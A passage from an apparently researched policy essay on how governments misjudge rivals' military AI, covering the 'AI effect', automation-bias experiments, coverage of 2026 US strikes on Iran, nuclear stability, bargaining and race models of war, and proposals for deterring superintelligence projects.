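The opposite mistake is to dismiss AI in weapons as hype. Some skepticism is reasonable, since earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI ended in disappointment and governments have reasons to exaggerate. Lindsay jokes that war "at machine speed" is "just 10 years away, and it always will be". He revives the arguments of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas pointed out that the programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons, that the enemy could change those weapons on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions beforehand.

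Those objections are still good reasons to doubt a particular system, but they don't justify dismissing all military AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a comparison in which 20 people in an American army corps, using the Pentagon's targeting software Maven, performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. A rival who dismissed Maven would badly underestimate how quickly American forces can find targets, although the comparison doesn't show how the software would cope with false data from an enemy. Lindsay also expects military AI to be used, but mostly where institutions are orderly, a condition more typical of a headquarters than a trench.

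Underestimating military AI can do as much harm as overestimating it. An official who thinks drone AI is just marketing may buy jammers that cut the link between drones and their operators, but these won't stop a drone that can recognise a target by itself. The official may also treat each failed prototype, such as Russia's Uran-9 ground robot, as confirmation and stop looking for further evidence.

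### The AI effect

The belief that AI never delivers is hard to disprove because people often stop calling a technique AI once it works, a habit known as the *AI effect*. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) gives the example of board games. People once thought a computer would have to be intelligent to win at checkers or chess. When computers won, people called it programming and chose Go, a harder game, as the test. Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson (2024), in *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence*, quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who recalled researchers joking that AI means "almost implemented".

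An air-defence system can be called "AI" in one decade and "software" in the next, even if its code stays the same. Early AI research relied heavily on symbols and written rules, which Lindsay says people now call "good old-fashioned AI". In the 1980s a salesman could fairly have called the if-then rules in the Aegis combat system AI. Once such rules became ordinary, he would have called them software. In 2020, SIPRI's researchers counted Aegis as AI again, of the "traditional, hard-coded" kind. Under the definition that Wood and colleagues prefer, it would be software because it doesn't learn from data.

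Even Horowitz, who warns about the effect, uses "AI" in two senses. He defines it as machines doing tasks that people once thought required human intelligence. That definition seems to cover the Soviet computers that watched for an American nuclear attack, but he writes that those systems "did not involve AI", apparently because they didn't use machine learning.

The effect can mislead an agency that counts a rival's "AI systems" over many years, because the count could fall as techniques become routine, even while the rival's forces improve. Two offices in the same government may also disagree about the same battery. Naval officers who have worked with Aegis for decades may see ordinary software where a new AI office sees a breakthrough.

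### What people count as AI

Surveys about everyday technology show that people use the term "AI" loosely. In November 2023, Gustafson and colleagues asked 1,527 American adults which technologies they considered AI.

| Technology | Share who considered it AI |
|---|---|
| Navigation apps | 31% |
| Language translation tools | 38% |
| Spelling and grammar checkers | 39% |
| Humanoid robots that can hold a conversation | 58% |
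| Virtual assistants | 60% |
| Chatbots | 61% |

They attribute the low figures to the AI effect. That's plausible, but the effect is a change over time, so to show it they would have to ask the same question before and after a technology became familiar. Some of the people who said no may also have had good reason, since a navigation app can find the shortest route using written rules.

Tech Brew (2025) reports a similar result from a Gallup survey of about 4,000 American adults. In the past week, 99% had used a product with AI features, but only 64% said they had. Gallup defined AI as computer systems "able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". That definition is broad enough to include a Patriot battery from 1984, which partly explains the gap.

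Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten mentioned chatbots, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Weapons were not among the answers that at least 3% of people gave. Most Americans are therefore probably more likely to think first of ChatGPT than of the Terminator when they hear about military AI, although a first association with AI is not a belief about weapons.

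These results seem to conflict with the complaint that people call all automation AI. Familiarity may explain the difference. People use navigation apps every day and think of them as software, but few have seen a missile battery select a target, so the battery seems intelligent. This is a guess, since none of these surveys reports a question about how people classify weapons. The surveys also don't measure how many people believe that AI weapons learn in the field.

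### Does knowing about AI help?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly, as they would if ignorance were the whole problem. The study included about 9,000 adults in nine countries, among them the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

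After most answers, participants received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. Separate questions measured each participant's familiarity with AI, knowledge of it and experience with it. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant switched answers after advice from the AI.

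| Measure of background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background in AI followed its advice most often. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. In their view, people with the least knowledge of AI distrust it, those with a little trust it too much, and those with the most come closest to trusting it the right amount.

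The experiment supports the curve better than it supports the claim about trusting AI too much. Switching answers was a mistake only when the advice was wrong, and it was often right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to accept help. The evidence about the most knowledgeable people is also limited, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

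The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues addresses the first problem by separating good advice from bad. In 2025 they ran the same experiment on 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public sample switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. When only rounds in which the AI was wrong were counted, the rates were about 18% and 8%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

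The cadets also paid more attention than the public sample to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time when it had been thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it hadn't, while the public sample switched about equally often in both cases. This is encouraging because the amount of testing also matters when officers judge a rival's system.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI about 45% of the time. This figure is probably too high. The number of rounds they counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so their count seems to include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

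It's hard to say how much of the cadets' advantage came from their education. They were already much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public sample. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the comparison group had answered three years earlier. Both experiments also measured how people use an AI that is helping them. Someone who overtrusts such a tool may also overrate a rival's AI, but neither experiment tested that.

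### Evidence about officials and analysts

The evidence about people who advise governments is thinner. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, surveyed experts and reviewed policy documents. AI researchers preferred to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers compared it to human thinking and behaviour. Krafft and colleagues point out that definitions based on comparison with humans fit hypothetical future systems better than systems already in use. An official using such a definition could see a rival's trained radar classifier and conclude that the rival has no AI. But policy documents show how governments write about AI, which may differ from how an intelligence analyst thinks about a particular weapon.

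Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (2022) is the study most directly relevant to rivals. It used survey experiments on American national security practitioners. According to the Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, the use of AI by either friendly or rival forces significantly affected the practitioners' crisis decisions. This suggests that beliefs about a rival's AI influence officials' decisions, but it does not show that those beliefs are wrong.

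In *Artificial Intelligence and the "Great Machine" Problem*, Whyte (2025) put American national security decision-makers through a simulated crisis. Some thought of AI as a "Great Machine" that could replace them completely. According to Virginia Commonwealth University's news service, these participants acted without restraint and made decisions that contradicted their training. Experience and education moderated participants' reactions to attacks in which AI assisted humans, but not to a threat like Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films. Expertise may therefore help less when officials imagine a more powerful AI.

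Schneider, in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, describes a similar pattern in wargames about cyber weapons. Players were given a cyber weapon that could attack an enemy's nuclear command system and told that its effects were uncertain. They often overestimated it anyway, and those with little nuclear expertise were more inclined to use it. Cyber weapons aren't AI, but like AI they are software that players can't see or test for themselves.

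None of these studies observed intelligence analysts estimating a real rival's AI. Analysts have classified evidence and colleagues who check their work, so they may do better than experiment participants, but the missile gap shows that they can also all make the same mistake. Surveys of how national security professionals see AI are fairly new. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) is based on a survey that began only in October 2025.

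### Hype periods, trust gaps and calibration

In his 2026 article, Horowitz describes how beliefs about a technology change as it matures. During a *hype period*, people think it works better than it does, and users are prone to *automation bias*, trusting a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz gives the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as an example. Disappointments and accidents can then lead to a *trust gap*, in which the technology has become better than people think. For example, leading Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading weapons even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. With enough experience, people reach *calibration*, where their expectations match what the technology can do.

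A crew can also trust a machine too little. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Horowitz calls his model notional, and some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a hype period. He is mainly interested in how armed forces see their own systems, but the model is also useful for thinking about how they see a rival's. Suppose a battery's trained classifier identifies 80 out of 100 tracks correctly. Its owner, in a hype period, believes the figure is 95. A neighbour that has read about several embarrassing failures believes it is 60.

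The neighbour is wrong about how well the weapon performs and will probably also be wrong about how the owner will use it. If it assumes that the owner shares its doubts, it will expect the crew to keep the automatic mode off, even though the owner is confident enough to leave it on. To predict how a rival will use a weapon, a government needs to know how good the rival *thinks* the weapon is. For example, the US Army came to trust Patriot's automatic mode more after 1991, and the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire on its own during the 2003 war. An observer who knew only the system's accuracy would have had trouble predicting either change.

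Over time, a system's owner should come to understand it better than a neighbouring state does, because the owner sees every test and false alarm, while the neighbour sees parades, press reports and the occasional accident. The neighbour may fall into a trust gap after a spectacular crash and return to a hype period after a well-edited video. The owner can also install a new model at any time, which makes everyone's experience with the old one less relevant, and the neighbour may not know about the change.

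### How headlines about the Iran strikes became beliefs

Coverage of the American strikes on Iran in 2026 shows how news stories can distort an estimate. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, analyses this coverage. It began with two reports, one that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and another that they had used Anthropic's model Claude, within Maven, to help with targeting. A reader who combined the two could easily conclude that a chatbot had chosen 1,000 targets in a day.

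RUSI describes Maven less dramatically, as a platform that brings data from many sources onto one screen and offers tools for tasks such as spotting objects, comparing plans, matching weapons to targets and estimating civilian harm. AI supports many of these tools, but how much they automate varies, and RUSI says it remains unclear how closely people supervised them in Iran. The number of strikes also depended on having enough aircraft and missiles, and on any target lists that planners had prepared before the war.

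Even a careful reader could confuse two claims about the 1,000 targets. RUSI refers to 1,000 targets *struck*, while Kane and Chaudhry wrote that Claude and Maven had *generated and ranked* about 1,000. These counts may differ because pilots don't necessarily attack every target the software proposes, and they can also attack targets that analysts chose months earlier. To learn how fast American forces can find new targets, a foreign analyst would need to know how many targets the software found during the war and people then approved.

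Official statements were also easy to misread. VOI, an Indonesian news site, reported on 12 March that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, had confirmed the use of AI. He said it cut the time to process large amounts of data from days to seconds, and that humans always made the final decision. A headline writer could shorten this to "AI cuts targeting from days to seconds", a much stronger claim because targeting includes the time people spend deciding.

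The coverage could also lead rivals to underestimate American AI. A strike on a school in Minab killed nearly 200 civilians, and many people wondered whether AI was to blame. RUSI thinks that AI tools were almost certainly involved somewhere in the process, but that the error apparently came from faulty historical data that people had failed to check. A rival who blamed the AI might conclude that American target recognition is poor and rely on camouflage that doesn't work. If RUSI is right, the strike is better evidence of how well American analysts maintain their records.

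The focus on targeting also drew attention away from less dramatic uses, such as logistics. RUSI notes that the Pentagon's logistics agency reports more than 200 uses of AI, with 55 models at different stages of deployment. Software that gets fuel and ammunition to the right place could affect a long war as much as faster targeting could, but it rarely makes the news.

Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026) reports that on 11 March, within two weeks of the first strikes, a journalist asked the Chinese defence ministry about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. The spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned against giving algorithms power over life and death. He added that a dystopia like the one in *The Terminator* "could one day come true", which Citizen Digital reported under the headline *China warns US AI military use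 can create 'Terminator' world*.

Jiang may have chosen the film because foreign audiences would recognise it, so his remark doesn't show what Chinese analysts believe about Maven. Those analysts may have much better information than the journalists. But officials in other countries who know Maven only from the news would have read about a chatbot, 1,000 targets and the Terminator, but very little about what the software does.

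## How misjudged AI capabilities can lead to arms races and war

A mistaken estimate of a rival's missile battery does harm mainly when a government acts on it, for instance by arming against a capability that doesn't exist or by starting a war it wrongly expects to win.

### Reactions to AI that nobody has built yet

In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues argued that military AI could upset relations between nuclear-armed states before the technology works, and even if it never does. Those relations depend on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. If both sides are confident that they could retaliate, neither has much reason to strike first. A government loses some of that confidence if it believes that a rival's AI will soon find its hidden missiles, whether or not the belief is true.

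Boulanin and colleagues describe five ways such a government might react. One is to join a capability race by investing heavily in its own AI. China, France, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had all published plans to compete in AI by then, although none explicitly connected AI with nuclear deterrence. The main danger is that a state afraid of falling behind may rush poorly tested software into systems linked to its nuclear forces.

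A government that can't afford to compete in AI might build more nuclear weapons instead. Russian analysts discussed this openly after 2014, when the United States announced a plan to keep its military lead through new technology. In the 1950s, the United States relied on short-range nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army, and Russia could now rely on them to offset American technology.

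The government might also change its nuclear doctrine. China and India have both promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but experts at SIPRI workshops thought either country might drop the promise if it doubted its forces would survive an attack. One expert added that American advances had not yet had a major effect on China's policy.

States might also react by putting their nuclear weapons on higher alert. In 2020 only Russia and the United States kept weapons ready to launch within minutes. If more countries did so, their leaders would have less time to check whether a warning was false. Some workshop participants doubted that fear of AI would cause this unless relations were already deteriorating badly.

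The most extreme reaction would be to automate the launch of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came close to this with a system called Perimeter. According to most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that transmitted the order to fire. The danger of automation was clear in 1983, when Soviet early-warning computers falsely reported an American attack and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Neither Perimeter nor the early-warning system used machine learning. Boulanin and colleagues thought it unlikely that a major nuclear power would remove people like Petrov altogether, though they were less sure about North Korea. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep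 control of nuclear weapons.

These reactions are informed guesses. Boulanin and colleagues also expected the latest machine learning to take many years, perhaps decades, to become usable military capability, but it reached drones sooner. Their argument about belief doesn't depend on the timetable, since a government may start building missiles today to counter AI it expects in 2035.

### The fear that AI will expose missile submarines

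Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy, because an attacker would first have to find them in the open ocean. Some scholars fear that AI will make them easier to find. Autonomous boats and underwater drones could be cheap enough to deploy in huge numbers, and software could combine their readings to locate and track each submarine.

Naval experts are very sceptical, mostly because of physics. Water muffles and distorts the signals that give a submarine away. A trained model may pick out a faint sound that a human operator would miss, but it can't recover a sound that never reached the sensor. A small underwater drone also has little room for batteries and must stay quiet to avoid being detected itself.

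An attacker would also have to find nearly all the submarines at sea, since one survivor could destroy many cities. If a search has a 50% chance of finding any given submarine, independently of the others, the chance of finding every one is 50% for a country with one submarine at sea, about 13% with three, and 0.02% with twelve. Countries with small fleets therefore have more reason to worry.

The assumption of independence fails where submarines have to pass through the same narrow waters. Boulanin and colleagues think the more realistic danger is that drones could watch a strait and raise the alarm whenever a submarine left for its patrol. This would particularly worry China, France, India and the United Kingdom. Following the submarine afterwards would be much harder, because crews practise evading pursuers.

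Newer assessments have not settled the matter. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that even watching the known routes of British and Chinese submarines would take so many sensors that navies would first need better batteries and smaller electronics. But he describes Task Force Ocean, an American naval research effort to collect ocean data and train software to track submarines better than people can. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) still says that autonomy in conventional weapons that could attack nuclear forces may threaten stability.

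A Chinese planner could read about Task Force Ocean and still not know whether it had produced anything useful. The planner can be confident about the physics of seawater, but not about how much an unseen American model can extract from a weak signal. Building more submarines or missiles would be an understandable precaution, but the Americans might take it as a sign of aggression.

Similar doubts apply to missiles on trucks. Drones could help an attacker find the trucks, but Horowitz points out that the attacker would also have to track all of them at once, send their positions to the weapons, and hit them before they moved.

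### Why confidence in retaliation matters

Horowitz argues that a state's reaction to AI depends largely on how secure it felt beforehand. A government that is sure it could retaliate gains little from handing nuclear decisions to software that might fail. That may be why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI at the core of their nuclear forces. A government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has more to gain from speed and may accept a greater risk of accidents. Horowitz suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples. He also thinks weak conventional forces may help explain Russia's interest in Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo.

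This is a good reason to expect the largest nuclear powers to react calmly to most news about a rival's AI. A neighbour that wrongly concludes that an air-defence battery contains a trained model can wait for better evidence as long as its own nuclear forces seem safe.

However, this reassurance depends on a state believing that its forces are secure. A state whose submarines are safe will still behave like an insecure state if it wrongly thinks a rival can track them. Secure forces therefore protect against most misjudgements of AI, but less well against the belief that AI has made those forces vulnerable.

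Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. SIPRI's 2025 paper describes a state using AI in a sophisticated cyberattack on a satellite that supports both kinds of force. The attacker might only want an advantage in a conventional war, but the victim could think the attack was meant to disable its nuclear deterrent. The victim would be more likely to think this if it also overestimated the attacker's AI.

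### How a wrong estimate can cause a war

Most military disputes don't involve nuclear weapons, and in these disputes a misjudgement can lead to war more directly. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war is costly, there should usually be a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. He argues that they may miss it because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to lie about them.

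A simplified version of his model shows how this could work with AI. Two states are bargaining over a territory worth 1. The challenger decides how much to concede, and the defender either accepts or fights. The winner of a war takes the whole territory, but each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The defender says AI has made its air defences much better. If that is true, the defender is strong and would win with probability 0.5. If it is a bluff, the defender is weak and would win with probability 0.3.

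A strong defender expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war, so it accepts any offer of at least 0.4. A weak defender expects only 0.2, so it accepts any offer of at least 0.2. The table shows what the challenger can expect from each offer.

| Challenger's offer | If the defender is weak | If the defender is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Concede 0.4 | Peace, challenger keeps 0.6 | Peace, challenger keeps 0.6 |
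| Concede 0.2 | Peace, challenger keeps 0.8 | War, challenger expects 0.4 |

Let *s* be the probability, in the challenger's opinion, that the defender is strong. The smaller offer is the better choice if

$$0.8(1-s) + 0.4s > 0.6$$

which is true whenever *s* is below one half. The challenger doesn't want a war, but it accepts some risk of one in the hope of keeping more territory.

Suppose the defender's claim is true, but the challenger suspects AI hype and puts *s* at 20%. By that estimate, the smaller offer is worth 0.72, so the challenger makes it, and the defender fights. Each side now expects only 0.4. If the challenger had believed the claim, it would have conceded 0.4, kept 0.6 and avoided the war.

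Suppose instead that the claim is false, but impressive videos have persuaded the challenger to put *s* at 70%. The smaller offer seems to be worth only 0.52, so the challenger concedes 0.4 when 0.2 would have been enough. There is no war, but the defender gains an extra 0.2 by bluffing. In this example, dismissing a real capability is therefore more dangerous than believing in a false one.

Whether an error crosses the threshold matters more than its size. A challenger whose estimate moves from 5% to 40% still makes the smaller offer, while one whose estimate moves from 45% to 55% switches to the larger one. Two careful analysts could easily disagree by ten percentage points about software that neither has seen.

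A strong defender can't solve the problem by announcing its strength. Fearon proves that if a defender can make an announcement without penalty, the challenger should ignore it, because a weak defender would make whatever announcement brought the best offer. In July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" over Austria's plans for Serbia. When the Russian foreign minister truthfully warned days later that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, German leaders largely discounted the warning for the reason Fearon gives.

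Proof would be more persuasive than words, but the defender can lose its advantage by providing it. Suppose the strong defender lets the challenger examine its target-recognition model, and the challenger learns enough to cut the defender's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.45. The challenger then needs to concede only 0.35. This is less than the 0.4 the defender expects from a war with the secret intact, so the defender would rather fight than prove its strength. The result is this extreme because the bargaining model lets the challenger make one final offer. In a longer negotiation, the defender could probably get some of what both sides save by avoiding war.

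Japan faced a similar choice before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately. The Japanese knew more about both armies because they had better intelligence and had recently reformed their own forces. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply told them how strong it was, and explaining the plan of attack could have ruined it. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

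States can also misjudge how much a rival is willing to suffer. Fearon shows that war is possible even when both sides agree on who would probably win, if one is unsure what losses the other would accept. AI could add to this uncertainty. A defender that can send drones instead of soldiers may be more willing to fight than before, and a challenger that doesn't know how well the drones work can't tell how much more willing.

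### Attacking before a rival's AI is ready

States with full information about each other can still go to war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, criticises models like the one above for assuming they never would. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Powell gives more weight to cases in which power is shifting quickly and the rising state can't credibly promise to restrain itself later.

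A belief about future AI could create this problem. Suppose two states share something worth 1 a year for the next ten years. If the first state attacks now, it has an even chance of taking everything, but the fighting destroys a fifth of the value, so on average it gets 0.4 a year, or 4 in total. Suppose it also believes that its rival will have AI next year that makes resistance hopeless. If it waits, it expects to get at most 1 before losing the rest, even if the rival hands over everything this year. The rival may sincerely promise to keep sharing, but nobody could enforce the promise once the AI worked.

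The first state may attack without being sure the AI will work, and so may start a war to stop a weapon that would have failed. Suppose the rival offers everything this year and, if the AI fails, an equal share in each later year. Waiting is then worth 1 plus 4.5 times the probability of failure. Attacking looks better once the first state puts the chance of the AI working above one third.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every mental task. They doubt that AGI would let the first country to build it dominate all others, but warn that if states believe it would, they will have an incentive to go to war to keep a rival from getting it. The invented numbers above leave out nuclear retaliation, which would make attacking a nuclear-armed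 rival far less attractive.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that knowing more about each other's AI doesn't always make states safer. The paper models a race to build the first extremely powerful AI, so it applies much better to AGI than to a missile battery.

Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − η. The *enmity*, η, ranges from 0, if a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

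With two teams, a team that knows only its own capability chooses

$$s = \min\left(1,\ \frac{c}{1+\eta}\right)$$

If both capabilities are public, the leader's choice depends on its lead, Δ:

$$s = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\Delta}{\eta}\right)$$

Suppose enmity is 1 and the teams have capabilities of 3.0 and 2.9. If each team knows only its own capability, both feel strong enough to take full precautions, and there is no risk of disaster. If they learn how close they are, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. But knowing a rival's capability can also reduce the risk. With capabilities of 1.3 and 0.3, a leader that doesn't know its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.65, which leaves a 35% risk. A leader that knows it is far ahead can take full precautions.

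The next table averages over all possible pairs of capabilities for two teams with an enmity of 1. The higher the maximum capability, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

| Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing, even about themselves | Each team knows only its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

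In these cases, public information is at least as dangerous as private information, and sometimes much more dangerous. When enmity is lower, private information can be more dangerous. For example, when enmity and maximum capability are both 0.5, the risk is 78% with private information and 67% with public information.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, changed one of the assumptions. In the earlier model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves luck, so they gave team *i* the following chance of beating team *j*:

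$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-m(k_i-k_j)]}$$

Here *k* is a team's score and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race, which is high when small leads matter a lot. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6, and more than 99% if it is 60.

They found that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, the order changes at an *m* of about 6. When luck matters more, a team gains little by cutting corners against a close rival, and the benefit of discovering a wide gap is greater. This correction is useful because a tiny lead in most military technologies does not bring total victory.

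Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. Americans learned from the launch of Sputnik that the Soviets were slightly ahead in a close race, and President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a higher priority. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because other explanations could also account for them. Emery-Xu and colleagues also attribute the American missile build-up to ignorance about Soviet forces, yet the build-up continued after the supposed missile gap had turned out not to exist.

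Another model, in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), focuses on the state that is behind. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or this state isn't very capable, it won't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

The states in these models may lack information, but they don't believe anything false, so the models don't show that states should want to be deceived about each other. Suppose a team with a capability of 3.0 wrongly believes that its rival has 2.9, when the rival has 1.0. The team would cut its safety to 0.1 and accept a 90% risk of disaster to win a race that it could have won safely. Something like this may have happened in the Second World War, when American leaders feared that Germany was close to an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb".

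### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using threats to keep states from racing. They expect that if one state aggressively tried to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, for instance by hacking it. They call this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. MAIM concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks.

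Such a threat works only if a state knows when its rival is getting close. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the proposal sets no clear line for states to monitor, and that sabotage might not stop a project for long. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that great powers would recognise the critical point before a rival passed it.

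These objections are strong even if intelligence is fairly good. Suppose that in a given year there is a 5% chance that a rival is really close to superintelligence. An agency would raise the alarm 90% of the time if the rival was close and 10% of the time if it wasn't. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is correct is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.1} \approx 32\%$$

About two in three alarms would be false, so a state that acted on the alarms would usually sabotage a project that posed no immediate threat. The victim might see the sabotage as the start of a war.

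Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They think states would consider sabotage with or without an official doctrine, and that stabilising measures could make the situation safer. Their point about how states might behave is reasonable, but it doesn't help states tell a true alarm from a false one. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not how close the researchers inside are to superintelligence.

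### Whether there is an AI arms race

Scharre (2021) argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that an AI arms race had not begun, although politicians and journalists often say it has. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which two or more rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Normal growth is about 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and may reach 25%. Scharre cited an estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, only 0.7% of a defence budget of more than $700 billion.

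Scharre's conclusion probably still holds under Wallace's definition, which concerns total military spending, although later estimates make AI spending alone look more like a race. The Belfer Center's figures for global military spending on AI imply growth of about 33% a year from 2023 to 2028, but even the $38.8 billion forecast for 2028 is only about 5.5% of the American defence budget of 2020. A military budget could still be growing fast enough to count as an arms race for other reasons, such as the war in Ukraine.

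The estimates also differ widely. Scharre cites $5 billion for the United States alone in 2020, which is more than the Belfer Center's figure for the whole world in 2022. A government comparing its own budget with a rival's could easily see a gap that comes only from different definitions of AI.

Scharre still considers the competition dangerous and calls it a security dilemma. One of his fears is that states will automate more and more decisions to keep up with each other's speed, until people can no longer control the fighting. In financial markets, a similar problem with automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded by halting trading automatically when prices move too fast, but states at war have no regulator that can stop the fighting.

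He also worries that a perceived race will lead armed forces to skip tests. Under pressure to meet a funding deadline, the programme for the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. Fear of a rival could create the same pressure, so a state that overestimates its neighbour's AI may put its own into service too early, endangering its own crews first.

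Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, is more willing than Scharre to speak of an arms race. She argues that the pursuit of military AI is speeding up modernisation and worsening the security dilemma, because each side fears falling behind. Scharre agrees about this fear, and the two differ mainly over the label. The label can still matter, because officials who think they are in a race are more likely to believe that caution could make them lose.

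### How much evidence there is

Nobody has yet shown that a mistaken belief about a rival's AI caused a war or a nuclear crisis. Horowitz says it is too early to measure how AI affects nuclear stability, and Zatsepina describes much of the debate as conceptual. Even research on ordinary arms races, which has many more cases to study, has produced mixed results. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite early studies that linked rapid arming to war, but a later study found that brief periods of rapid arming didn't raise the risk. Another found that most arms races were associated with more conflict, except those between bitter rivals or those involving nuclear weapons.

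Wargames and survey experiments fill some of the gap. The studies of American security practitioners make it plausible that beliefs about a rival's AI would affect a real crisis. But researchers choose what players know about the enemy, and players don't have to live with the results. Games are better at showing that a belief changes decisions than at showing how often real governments hold it.

In February 2019, India and Pakistan bombed each other's territory after a suicide attack in Kashmir, reportedly without changing the alert status of their nuclear weapons. Boulanin and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt that a misidentified drone would start a nuclear war in South Asia. The crisis is only limited evidence, however, because both countries were just beginning to acquire armed drones, and neither had to predict what the other's autonomous aircraft would do.

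## Ways to verify military AI, and what each would cost

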